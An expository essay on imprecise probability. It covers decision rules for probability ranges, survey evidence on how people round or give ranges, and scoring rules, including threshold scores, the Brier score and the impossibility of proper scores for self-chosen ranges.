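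Defenders of ranges compare the set of probabilities to a committee. One member thinks the claim is 90% likely, and will reasonably become 90% sure of heads on seeing the claim or 10% sure on seeing its denial. Another thinks the claim is 10% likely and will move the opposite way. Each expects their probability of heads after the toss to average 50%, so none of them should change their mind beforehand. The range is the same after either result, but the members' order within it is reversed, which the two limits alone don't show.

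Walley gives a more natural example. Someone tosses a fair coin, then sets a second coin to show either the same side or the opposite one, and you have no idea which they chose. Your probability that the first coin landed heads is 50%. If you then learn that the second coin shows heads, the first certainly landed heads if the person matched it and certainly landed tails if they reversed it. Your probability therefore widens from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%.

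Dilation can still be costly. Suppose that before you see White's coin, your friend offers you a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 on heads. It is worth 50 cents, so you should buy it. Once you have seen the coin, the ticket is worth anywhere from 10 to 90 cents. If you judge by the worst case, you will refuse it and give up an expected gain of 5 cents. It would therefore make sense to pay up to 5 cents not to look. Someone who puts the claim at exactly 50% would buy the ticket either way.

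### Choosing with a range

Maximin judges each option by its worst case. Suppose a town can spend $30,000 on flood defences to prevent $100,000 of damage, and the chance of a flood is 20% to 40%. Without the defences, the expected damage is between $20,000 and $40,000. The worst case is $40,000, which is more than the defences cost, so under maximin the town builds, just as it would if the chance of a flood were 40%. If the same town were offered a ticket that pays $1 in a flood, it would value the ticket as if the chance were 20%.

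The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but the answer can depend entirely on one end of the range. Under this rule, the town should build if the chance of a flood is 5% to 31%, but not if it is 5% to 29%. Carr's objection is therefore much stronger against people who use the worst case.

Under a different rule, called maximality, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in your range. Walley uses this rule to eliminate any option that some alternative beats across the whole range, and lets you choose freely among the rest. With a 20% to 40% chance of a flood, the town may therefore build or not.

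The two rules also differ from the one Elga considers, under which an option must be best on at least one probability. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and can choose $10 if it lands heads, $10 if it lands tails, or $4 for certain. Whatever the probability of heads, one of the two bets is worth at least $5 on average, so the $4 is never best. But neither bet beats the $4 on every probability, so maximality allows it, and the worst-case rule requires it.

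Maximality often gives no recommendation. Moderate uncertainty about each of several steps can add up to severe uncertainty about the result. If a plan needs five independent steps to succeed and each has a 70% to 90% chance, the plan has a 17% to 59% chance. Andreas Mogensen applies similar reasoning to charities. Giving out bed nets against malaria saves lives, but it may also affect population growth, and through it the environment, technology and the distant future. If your range covers all the reasonable ways of weighing these effects, maximality permits giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead. Some philosophers think this conclusion absurd enough to count against ranges.

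DiGiovanni replies that the trouble comes from trying to judge an action by all its effects for all time. Maximality still rules out wandering blindly into a road, because on any reasonable probability you are more likely to get hurt there than on the pavement. Where it leaves several options open, you can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now. This reply works for individuals who have such reasons, but it's less useful to the town council, which cares only about money and still has to decide whether to build.

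In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis compared ranges with exact probabilities in a betting game. They programmed players to bet on coins whose chance of heads, unknown to the players, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In each of 1,000 games, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at odds that changed from game to game. One player had exact probabilities and began by treating every bias as equally likely. The others started with a set of probabilities and, between them, used nine rules for choosing among the three options.

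The player with exact probabilities earned the most on average. Some others matched it on some coins, but none ever beat it. Abstaining, which many defenders of ranges consider a strength, reduced earnings because even a few tosses gave enough information to bet profitably. The cautious players were also more likely to end with a net loss, since they had fewer winnings to offset their losing bets.

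This result is awkward for defenders of ranges, because the coin of unknown bias is a standard example in their favour. They could reduce the loss by starting with a narrower range, but that range would represent less of the players' initial ignorance. However, the game favours quick learners, because each coin kept the same bias for a thousand games and a poor starting guess soon stopped mattering. Someone forecasting the effects of a pause in AI development has no such series to learn from, and could act on a poor guess without ever finding out that it was poor.

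## Bounds as partial reports of a number, and what surveys find

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is exactly 34% can truthfully say "above 30%". On the third view of bounded forecasts, most bounds are partial reports of this kind. Speakers may give them to save effort or because the form has no room for an exact figure.

To interpret such a report, a listener needs to know how the forecaster turned their number into words. If the forecaster always names the highest multiple of ten below their number, "above 30%" means 30% to 40%. If their form offers only "above 30%" and "below 30%", the same words could mean anything from 30% to 100%.

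### Rounding

Most people round probabilities heavily. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied nearly 3,000 German households that had divided 100% among possible inflation rates for the coming year. Of these, 92% used only multiples of five, and 71% used only multiples of ten.

A reported "50%" alone doesn't show how coarsely the person rounded, but their other answers can help. Someone who answers twenty questions with only 0%, 50% and 100% might say "50%" for anything between 25% and 75%. Someone who also gives answers like 35% and 62% probably means something close to 50%. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using such patterns to replace each reported number with a range. They found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, and some people rounded much more coarsely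 than others.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people surveyed repeatedly between 2002 and 2014 rounded their answers in much the same way each time. About half gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. Greater precision near the ends makes sense because an event with a 5% chance is five times as likely as one with a 1% chance, while few decisions depend on the difference between 48% and 52%.

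Some surveys allow only rounded answers. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes interviews in India in which older people put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely they were to reach a certain age. The researchers chose ten beans to keep the task easy, but this meant that nobody could express a chance of 35%.

A rounded number doesn't always stand for a finer one. When Dovern and Glas's survey asked households why they had rounded, 41% said the round figures were their actual expectations. Another 24% wanted to simplify their answers and 7% wanted to save time. These two groups fit the partial-report view best, because they may well have had finer figures that they didn't give. Only 14% said they had rounded because they were uncertain, and their forecasts were no more spread out across the possible inflation rates than those of the other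 rounders. Not every round number is therefore a sign of an imprecise belief.

### Official likelihood scales

Some organisations have written rules for turning probabilities into words. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service say "slight chance" for a 20% chance of rain, "chance" for 30% to 50% and "likely" for 60% to 70%. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US intelligence agencies have scales that cover any subject they write about.

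| Phrase | UN climate panel | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The American categories are adjacent but don't overlap, so only one phrase fits an event that an analyst gives a 70% chance. The climate panel's categories overlap, so a 95% chance is "very likely" and also "likely", which taken literally is a directional forecast with a threshold of 66%. A reader can take "likely" to mean 66% to 90% only by assuming that the panel always chooses the narrowest phrase that fits.

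British intelligence analysts use a scale with gaps, in which "highly unlikely" covers 10% to 20% and "unlikely" covers 25% to 35%. An analyst whose estimate is 22% must round it before choosing a phrase.

A phrase from such a scale can also express doubts about a number that somebody has calculated. In its 2013 report, the climate panel considered how much the world would warm by the end of the century. It described the range that contained the middle 90% of the climate models' results as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. "Very likely" would have matched the models' 90%, but the panel chose the weaker phrase to allow for uncertainties that the models left out. The 90% wasn't the panel's own probability, and the panel may not have had an exact one.

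### Asking older Americans for an exact figure

The Health and Retirement Study normally asks for a single number between 0 and 100. If someone volunteers a range, the interviewer asks them to give one value instead. We can therefore learn little from decades of these answers about whether people have single numbers in mind.

For the 2016 survey, Giustinelli and colleagues wrote follow-up questions to find out. They analysed the answers of 1,255 people who did not have dementia. The questions came in this order:

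1. What is the percent chance that you will develop dementia in the future?
2. Was that an exact answer, or were you rounding or approximating?
3. (For those who had rounded) What is the chance without rounding? If you are uncertain, you may give a range, such as "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" or "greater than 80 percent".

People who answered "don't know" to the first question because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range. 35% called their first answer exact, 14% had rounded it and then gave a single figure, and 47% held imprecise probabilities, which nearly all of them expressed as a range. The remaining 4% fit none of these groups. Almost a third of the people who gave a single figure had rounded it at first.

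The median range was 20 points wide. Among people who had first given a number, 28% gave a range of exactly 10 points and 33% gave one of exactly 20 points, but one range in ten covered 80 points or more. Half of all ranges began at 0%, so they amount to directional forecasts such as "below 20%". Only 2% of the ranges ran from 0% to 100%.

Poor understanding of probability doesn't seem to explain the ranges. More educated people were more likely to give them, and people who scored higher on cognitive ability were about as likely to give them as anyone else. People who first said 50% gave a range 48% of the time, compared with 54% for people whose first answer was neither 0% nor 50%. This contradicts the suggestion by some psychologists that 50% is a code for "no idea".

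The partial-report view implies that people who admit to rounding will give a finer number when an interviewer asks for one. The 180 people who had rounded and then gave a single figure mostly did not. A third of them repeated their first answer, 161 gave a multiple of ten, and only five gave a figure that wasn't a multiple of five. Some did become more precise, as about two thirds of the 74 who had first said 0%, 50% or 100% moved to another multiple of ten. But if these people had numbers like 34% in mind, few reported them when asked.

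Some of the "exact" answers are also hard to take literally. About a third of the people who called their answer exact had said 0%, although medical estimates of the lifetime risk of dementia for comparable people range from 14% to 37%. Hardly anyone can have had evidence that they were certain never to get it, and some probably meant only that they didn't expect to.

The first and later answers often conflict. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their own number, and 15% gave one that missed it by more than ten points. The researchers treat the later answer as the person's true belief and the first as a quick, error-prone version of it. Many people may instead have had no settled belief and worked out both answers during the interview, giving the second a little more thought.

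People who began with a range were more consistent. When interviewers pressed 78 of them for a single value, 91% named one inside their range, though only 17% chose the midpoint.

### German firms that could choose

Giustinelli and colleagues offered most people a range only after they had given a number and said they had rounded it. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, let firms choose between the two formats from the start. Every quarter from 2013 to 2017, they asked German manufacturers how likely their sales were to increase in the quarter that had just begun. Firms could give one probability, the two ends of a range, or "don't know". Between 300 and 400 firms took part each time, and a senior manager usually answered.

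Managers were certain either way in 18% of the answers. Of the rest, 28% were ranges, with an average width of 17 points. Among the 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76% gave a range at least once. A firm that gave a single number in one quarter had a 19% chance of giving a range the next quarter, and a firm that gave a range had a 45% chance of giving another. The choice between a range and a single number therefore seems to depend heavily on the quarter as well as on the manager.

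The firms' other answers support this. Ranges were most common when a firm expected its sales growth to be close to zero, when a small surprise could decide whether sales rose or fell. The share of ranges also jumped during the Greek debt crisis in the first half of 2015. It rose most among large firms and exporters, which had more reason than small firms selling at home to worry about Greece.

In a 2018 follow-up survey, nearly two thirds of firms said they chose a range when they expected unusual sales, and about 40% said they did so when they were being especially cautious. Caution makes a range harder to interpret, because a manager may widen a forecast to prepare for a bad quarter. The range then depends on what the firm wants to avoid as well as on what the manager believes.

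Managers who gave ranges were no less sophisticated than the others. About 80% of firms took their survey answers from regular quantitative planning, whether or not they had ever given a range. The midpoints of the ranges were about as poorly calibrated as the single numbers. Sales rose more often than forecast when managers gave a low probability, and less often when they gave a high one.

### Whether the question creates the range

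Some people in the dementia survey may have given a range only because the interviewer offered one. The survey first asked about either buying long-term care insurance or entering a nursing home, and only a handful of people volunteered a range. By the time they reached the dementia question, they had heard that ranges were acceptable, and 6.5% volunteered one. The wording of the offer may also have encouraged ranges, since it began "If you are uncertain about the chances" and few people are certain about their chance of dementia.

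The best evidence that the ranges are more than a product of the format is that people gave fewer of them when asked to suppose they had more information. In another part of the survey, interviewers asked people how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance, then asked them to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia and to answer again. The follow-up questions were the same, but the share of people with imprecise probabilities fell from 42% to 25% when they supposed they would not develop dementia, and to 17% when they supposed they would. For entering a nursing home, the share fell from 46% to 27% and 25%, respectively.

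A weakness of this test is that the hypothetical questions came after the others, so people could have noticed by then that calling an answer exact ended the follow-ups. That can't explain the German results, because firms had no follow-ups to avoid and the share of ranges rose and fell with events. *Capturing richer information*, a study of a survey format that takes ranges as answers, also found that people gave wider ranges when a question's wording made them less certain.

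When a form asks everybody for limits, some people leave them blank. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* analyses the answers of 924 people who read statements containing phrases such as "very unlikely" and were asked for a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of each probability. They skipped about 17% of the lowest estimates but only 11% of the best ones. For "very unlikely" they skipped 24% of the lowest estimates, perhaps because they couldn't say where the phrase stops applying.

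Nobody has measured how many of the dementia ranges resulted from the question format. Researchers could measure this by offering a random half of the sample a range immediately and the other half a range only after they had given a number. Giustinelli and colleagues considered such an experiment, but it would have left fewer people answering each version. Their 47% is therefore best read as the share of people who will express imprecision when a survey makes it easy. The German 28% can't serve as a check because both the people and the question were different.

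### What the answers can settle

Elga's claim is about perfectly rational people, so the habits of survey respondents can't refute it. They do count against a more casual argument, that people must have a single number in mind because they can always name one under pressure. Nearly everyone who volunteered a range could also name a number, but a person can do that without having believed the number beforehand, and the many people whose range excluded their first number can't have held it very firmly.

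The findings give more support to the view that belief is often a range, but not every range people report is an imprecise belief. People may also give a range when they have an exact probability that they expect to change. Suppose Anna and Ben both think they have an 80% chance of entering a nursing home if they develop dementia and a 20% chance if they don't. Anna puts her chance of dementia anywhere from 10% to 40%, so her chance of entering a nursing home is between 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, which is an imprecise belief. Ben puts his chance of dementia at exactly 25%, so his chance of entering a nursing home is exactly 35%. But he may still answer "20% to 80%", because he knows that his chance will become either 20% or 80% once he finds out whether he has dementia. Both would give exact answers to the hypothetical questions, which ask them to assume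 that they will or won't develop dementia, so the fall in the number of ranges doesn't show which of them is more typical.

Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2022), in slides on the German survey, say that they asked about a yes-or-no event to avoid this confusion. A careful reasoner who has several possible probabilities in mind, and knows how much weight to give each, must average them into one number for such an event. Ben's answer would then be a mistake, but an easy one to make, and a survey that accepts a range can't detect it. An interviewer could ask whether he would still want a range if he had to bet today.

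The partial-report view fits the German households that rounded to simplify or save time, and the Americans who replaced 50% with 40% when an interviewer asked for an exact figure. It is a poor general account, since nearly half of the people in the dementia survey didn't give an exact number when they had the chance. Its defenders can reply that these people do have exact numbers but can't tell what they are. No survey could refute that reply, because any answer would be consistent with it.

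People's insurance plans offer a rough way to compare their ranges with the single numbers they gave first. Among people with imprecise beliefs and no long-term care insurance, those whose first answer put their chance of dementia ten points higher were no more likely to plan to buy insurance. When the top of each person's range is used instead, a chance ten points higher goes with a 1 to 2 point higher chance of buying. This would be expected if people insure against the worst case and the range better reflects the beliefs they act on. But the estimates come from just over 200 people, and their margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

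## Scoring "above 30%" and preset ranges

If a forecaster has an exact probability in mind, a scorer can reward an honest "above 30%" without learning it. Let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let a be the threshold. The answer "above" earns X − a, and "below" earns nothing. With a threshold of 30%, "above" gains 0.7 if it rains and loses 0.3 if it stays dry, the same as buying a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

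A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at q expects to score q − a by answering "above". This is positive when q is over 30% and negative when it is under, so the honest answer always has the best expected score. A forecaster at 31% expects to gain 0.01 and one at 99% expects to gain 0.69, but both answer "above", so the scorer learns only which side of the threshold they are on.

The town deciding whether to build flood defences faces the same bet. By building, it gains $70,000 if a flood comes and loses $30,000 if none does, a payoff of $100,000 × (X − 0.3). A forecaster with a positive total score at this threshold would have made the town money.

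The threshold score also penalizes mistakes that a calibration check does not detect. A forecaster who says "above 30%" for ten certain events and ten impossible ones passes the calibration check but scores only 10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = 4. A forecaster who says "above" for the certain events and "below" for the impossible ones scores 7.

### Who picks the threshold

This rule fails if forecasters can choose the threshold. "Above 0%" earns X, which is 0.3 more than "above 30%" whether or not it rains, so everyone would say "above 0%". Adding a bonus for higher thresholds doesn't help if the bonus depends only on the threshold. Every forecaster would pick the threshold a that maximizes the bonus minus a, whatever they believed about rain.

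The asker therefore has to set the threshold or draw it at random. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) describes a simple way to draw it at random in experiments. The experimenter shows you a hundred questions. Each offers a choice between $20 if it rains and a stated chance of $20, which rises from 1% in the first question to 100% in the last. You say where you would switch from the bet on rain to the stated chance. The experimenter then picks one question at random and gives you the option you preferred in it.

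If you think rain is 30% likely, you should switch at about 30%. If you claim 40% instead, nothing changes unless the experimenter draws a question between 31% and 39%, in which case you are left with a 30% chance of $20 when you could have had a better chance. Overstating or understating the probability can only hurt you.

Both options in Healy's list offer the same prize, so you only have to pick the likelier one. This avoids a weakness of the simple bet, which someone who dislikes losing money might refuse at a threshold of 30% even if they thought rain was 35% likely.

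The evidence on whether people answer such lists honestly is mixed. Healy reports an experiment by Holt and Smith in which people's answers came closest to the correct probabilities when they saw the choices as a list. They did worse when the experimenters described the same procedure as a random draw, and worse still under a rule based on squared errors. In an experiment by Brown and Healy, people did not answer truthfully when one screen showed the whole list, but did when each question appeared on its own screen in random order. The argument that people will answer honestly depends on them treating each question as a separate choice, and they may not do so when they see the full list.

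### Adding up the thresholds

A forecaster who gives a point forecast answers all of these questions at once. Suppose a scorer uses ten thresholds, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. A forecaster who reports 30% has in effect said "above" to the first three and "below" to the rest. They earn 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 2.55 if it rains and lose 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.45 if it stays dry.

With every possible threshold between 0 and 1, the sum becomes an integral. A forecaster who reports p says "above" to every threshold up to p and earns

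∫₀ᵖ (X − a) da = pX − p²/2

For a report of 0.3, this is 0.255 if it rains and −0.045 if it stays dry. Both values are a tenth of the totals for ten thresholds.

The result is the Brier score in another form. Because X is either 0 or 1, X² equals X, and so

(p − X)² = X − 2(pX − p²/2)

The forecaster can't influence X, so maximizing earnings from the thresholds is the same as minimizing the Brier score. For example, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 40% accepts every bet with a threshold between 30% and 40%. Each has an expected loss between 0 and 0.1, or 0.05 on average, and they cover a tenth of the scale, so the total expected loss is 0.005. The expected Brier score rises by twice that amount, from 0.21 to 0.22.

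If a scorer used this formula to score forecasters who choose their own thresholds, giving pX − p²/2 for "above p", a forecaster who believes 45% would do best by saying "above 45%". The answer would then be equivalent to a point forecast of 45%.

### Which thresholds count

Most proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events, including the Brier score, are weighted sums of threshold scores. Mark Schervish proved this in 1989, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, gives a short version that also covers rules whose scores jump as the forecast changes.

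Scoring rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right weights depend on the decisions you expect to face. The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet at a random price, with the same stakes at every price. The logarithmic score is better suited to the chance that your house will burn down, since you would pay much more for insurance at 1% than at 0.01%. It still isn't a perfect fit, because you would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million.

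Equal weights don't suit someone with a single decision to make. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that a 90% threshold counts as much as a 5% one, even for someone who uses only one of them. The flood-prone town would learn more from its forecaster's record at the 30% threshold than from the forecaster's Brier score.

Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, studied thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists edited computer-generated probabilities to make these forecasts. Where storms were listed only as "possible" in a separate outlook, they often cut higher figures to 29%. Over most of the tropics, they also raised the chance of a storm to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain was above 34%, which put a storm icon on the public forecast.

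For forecasts one day ahead, the edited version had a better Brier score than the computer's, but it was worse for anyone who would act at a threshold between 22% and 29%. Loveday and colleagues blame the edits that cut forecasts to 29%. This seems unlikely, because a forecast cut from 40% to 29% is still above a threshold of 28%. The edits that raised low forecasts to 30% are probably a better explanation, since they would have led people with thresholds in the twenties to act on weak evidence.

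### Choosing from a fixed list of ranges

Many forecasters have to choose from a preset list of ranges. Scoring the midpoint of the chosen range, the obvious method, can reward dishonesty. Suppose the ranges are 0–50%, 50–60% and 60–100%, and a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%. The table compares midpoint scoring with the sum of the threshold scores at 50% and 60%, the boundaries between the ranges.

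| Range reported | Midpoint | Expected Brier score of midpoint (lower is better) | Threshold scores if it rains / stays dry | Expected threshold score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 25% | 0.2875 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 50–60% | 55% | 0.2575 | +0.5 / −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 60–100% | 80% | 0.37 | +0.9 / −1.1 | −0.20 |

Under midpoint scoring, a forecaster whose probability is 45% does best by reporting 50–60%, because 45% is closer to 55% than to 25%. Forecasters will always pick the range with the nearest midpoint, so they will switch from the first range to the second at 40%, halfway between the midpoints 25% and 55%, and from the second to the third at 67.5%. A report of "50–60%" would then mean anything from 40% to 67.5%.

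The switching points match the edges of the ranges only if neighbouring ranges are equally wide. Mitchell and Ferro prove that midpoint scoring is proper if and only if all the ranges have the same width.

Summing the threshold scores rewards honest reporting for ranges of any width. Suppose the ranges are below 50%, 50–60% and above 60%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 45% expects to lose points by saying "above 50%" and to lose more by also saying "above 60%", so the lowest range is best. For a forecaster at 55%, the expected scores for the three ranges are 0, 0.05 and 0, and at 65% they are 0, 0.15 and 0.20, so the honest range scores highest in both cases.

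Mitchell and Ferro also prove that every strictly proper score for a fixed list of ranges is a weighted sum of the threshold scores at the edges, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. The proof uses the case of a forecaster whose belief is exactly at an edge. If their belief were slightly lower, they should report the lower range, and if it were slightly higher, the upper range. Expected scores change smoothly with belief, so at the edge the two ranges must have the same expected score.

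Suppose the edge is at a, and that reporting the upper range instead of the lower one earns an extra R if it rains and an extra D if it stays dry. For the two to be equally good at a,

aR + (1 − a)D = 0

R must therefore be some multiple of 1 − a, and D the same multiple of −a, so together they are a multiple of the threshold score, X − a. The multiple must be positive. If it were negative, forecasters would do best by reporting the wrong side, and if it were zero, they would have no reason to prefer either range. Nicolas Lambert and others had already proved more general results, but this argument is enough for yes-or-no events.

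The weights are up to the scorer. To stay close to the Brier score, Mitchell and Ferro choose weights that give a range from a to b a simple score, with lower scores better:

(X − a)(X − b)

This amounts to weighting each edge by the combined width of the two ranges that meet there. If the forecaster believes q, the expected score is (q − a)(q − b) + q(1 − q). The first term is negative only when q lies inside the range, and the forecaster can't change the second, so the range containing q has the lowest expected score. If the range shrinks to a single number p, the score becomes (p − X)², the ordinary Brier score.

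This formula still needs a fixed list of ranges. A forecaster who could choose any range would report 0–100%, because it scores zero whether or not it rains, and no honest forecaster can do better than zero on average with any range.

Threshold scores can also compare ranges with point forecasts, by checking which side of each edge the point forecast falls on. The Australian storm outlook has three categories: "nil" for a chance below 10%, "possible" for 10% to 30%, and "likely" for 30% or more. Loveday and colleagues scored the team that wrote the outlook and a computer system's point forecasts at the 10% and 30% edges, weighted equally. They used penalties instead of rewards, with a penalty of 3.2 points for a storm after a forecast of "nil". The team's average penalty was about 0.05 lower than the computer system's. A newer version of the system did about as well as the team.

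### Rain in Britain and Australia

Mitchell and Ferro used point forecasts of rain from the British and Australian weather services to measure how much midpoint scoring distorts real forecasts. The British data covered two places, Heathrow Airport and Eskdalemuir in Scotland, for about two years, with forecasts from 6 hours to two weeks ahead. The Australian data covered 18 places for 290 days, with forecasts up to a week ahead. Each service's preset ranges varied in width.

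Mitchell and Ferro's test used calculated choices of range, not choices made by real forecasters. They assumed that each point forecast was the forecaster's honest belief, and worked out which range would give the best expected score under midpoint scoring. They then counted how often that range differed from the one containing the forecast.

For forecasts 12 hours ahead, it differed 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth Airport. With the Australian ranges instead of the British ones, the Heathrow rate was 6%. Across all places and forecast lengths, Mitchell and Ferro put the rate at roughly 0% to 15%, and the dishonest range was always next to the honest one.

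At Perth, the dishonest reports were all near the ends of the scale. The lowest Australian ranges are 0–2.5%, 2.5–7.5% and 7.5–15%. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 3%, that belief falls in the second range but is closer to the midpoint of the first (1.25%) than to the midpoint of the second (5%), so the forecaster does best by reporting 0–2.5%. The public would then think rain slightly less likely than the forecaster does.

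Switching to a proper score did not materially change how skilled the forecasters appeared. This makes sense because forecasters gain from a dishonest range only when their belief is near an edge, and the gain is usually very small. In the Perth example, misreporting improves the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, compared with 0.03 for the forecaster in the table who believes 45%. Real forecasters would probably never notice such small gains, so the rates from the test are likely to be too high for lists like these. Mitchell and Ferro are more worried about what the scores mean. If forecasters do misreport, their scores measure what they published rather than what they believed, so comparing two forecasters' scores may not show which is the better judge.

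Scorers can easily fix the Australian list by scoring each range at a round figure instead of its midpoint. The figures are 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, 95% and 100%, and the edges of the ranges lie halfway between them. Each forecaster then does best by choosing the range whose figure is nearest their own probability, which is always the range that contains it. No set of figures does this for the British list, which needs the threshold scores.

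### One number assumed

These results all assume that the forecaster has an exact probability. Levinstein notes that Schervish's theorem gives a person a single scoring rule only under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a weather service whose computers produce a number, but less so for the people in the dementia survey who gave ranges.

Suppose a forecaster's belief is a range from 20% to 40%. They can honestly say "above" at a threshold of 10% and "below" at 50%. At 30%, "above" has an expected score anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1, so the score gives them no clear reason to choose either answer. Choosing from a list of preset ranges is no easier if the edge of one falls inside their own range.

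Healy's list would make this person name one switching point, although they may have no reason to prefer 25% to 35%. Healy also warns that people who dislike unknown odds, such as those who prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn, may not answer truthfully if they treat the random draw and the event as one combined gamble. Rewarding forecasters whose belief is a range is a separate, harder problem.

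## Scoring ranges that forecasters choose themselves

Forecasters who can choose any range can always give 0% to 100%, which is never wrong, so a score has to penalise width. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to do this. Their version scores the end of the range closer to the outcome and adds a penalty for width, with lower scores being better. For a rain forecast, that end is the upper limit if it rains and the lower limit if it stays dry.

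It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Without a penalty, a forecast of a 20% to 40% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if it rains and 0.2² = 0.04 if it stays dry. The table compares two penalties with ordinary Brier scores for point forecasts.

| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40%, penalty equal to the width | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 20–40%, penalty a quarter of the width | 0.41 | 0.09 |
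| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |

With the larger penalty, "30%" scores better than "20% to 40%" whatever the weather, so someone who believes the range should report "30%" instead. With the smaller penalty, the range scores better than "33%" whatever the weather, so someone who believes exactly 33% should report the range. A penalty of 0.0756 avoids both problems, but it gives "20% to 40%" exactly the same scores as "34%", so people who believe the range have no reason to report it rather than "34%".

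### Why no penalty works

Singh and colleagues prove that every score for self-chosen ranges has this problem. They call a score strictly proper if an honest range does at least as well on average as any other report, whichever probability in the range is correct, and does better for at least one of those probabilities. For a forecaster with an exact probability, this is the ordinary definition.

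Suppose Leo believes the chance of rain is 20% to 40%, and Ida believes it is exactly 30%. If the chance is 30%, Leo's honest range must do at least as well on average as "30%", because 30% is in his range. Ida's honest "30%" must also do at least as well as Leo's range, so the two reports must have the same expected score. The same argument applies to every other probability in Leo's range, so at each one his range must have the same expected score as an honest point forecast.

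Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.24 at 40%. Leo's range gets a score of R if it rains and D if it stays dry, so its expected score is pR + (1 − p)D, a straight line in p. If that line passes through 0.16 at 20% and 0.24 at 40%, it gives 0.20 at 30%, which is better than the honest forecast's 0.21. Ida would then do better by claiming Leo's range.

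Other strictly proper scores for point forecasts fail for the same reason, because an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against their belief, is never a straight line over any range. Suppose it were straight between 20% and 40%. The expected score of reporting "30%" is also a straight line. It meets the honest line at 30% and can't go below it anywhere, so the two lines are the same between 20% and 40%. Someone who believed 25% would then get the same expected score by saying "30%", and the score would not be strictly proper.

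Requiring only that honesty never lowers the expected score doesn't help much. The range 0–100% contains every probability, so the expected score for honest forecasts would have to change linearly with the probability across the whole scale. Every forecast, except perhaps 0% and 100%, would then get the same scores, and identical scores give forecasters no reason to be honest.

Seidenfeld and colleagues assume less about what forecasters want, only that they may choose any report that scores at least as well as the honest one whether or not it rains. But they require the score to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the range makes only a small change in the score. A range can move gradually from "10% to 20%" to "60% to 80%" by two routes. One raises the upper limit to 80% and then the lower limit to 60%, while the other raises both limits together. Unless the starting and final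 ranges have the same score for rain, each route passes through every rain score in between. Some range on one route must therefore have the same score for rain as a different range on the other. Whichever of these two ranges scores better in dry weather scores at least as well as the other whether or not it rains, so a forecaster who believes the other has no reason to report it.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, consider which assumption to give up. Dropping continuity helps little, because the argument works within any small set of neighbouring ranges, so the score would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties for some reports doesn't help either. Joyce would give up the assumption that a range's accuracy is a single number. If it rains, Leo's range might have every Brier score from 0.36 to 0.64, one for each probability in it. This set of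 scores may describe his accuracy well, but it doesn't determine how much to pay him.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to require only that the honest range be one of the acceptable reports. They also assume some natural conditions, for example that one range scores better than another if all its probabilities are closer to the truth, and prove that every range must then score the same as some point forecast inside it. The table shows why. If some point forecast beat a range in both kinds of weather, nobody should report the range. If the range beat some point forecast in both, nobody should report that point forecast. To avoid both problems, the range must score the same as some point forecast.

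Scoring every range at its midpoint meets these conditions, but it gives "0% to 100%" the same score as "50%". Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that such a score is useless for finding out what people believe. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, using different assumptions, concluded that accuracy alone never gives anyone a reason to hold a range instead of a number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree, but say the case for ranges never depended on accuracy. In their view, a range shows how good the evidence behind a forecast is, as with the tested and untested coins.

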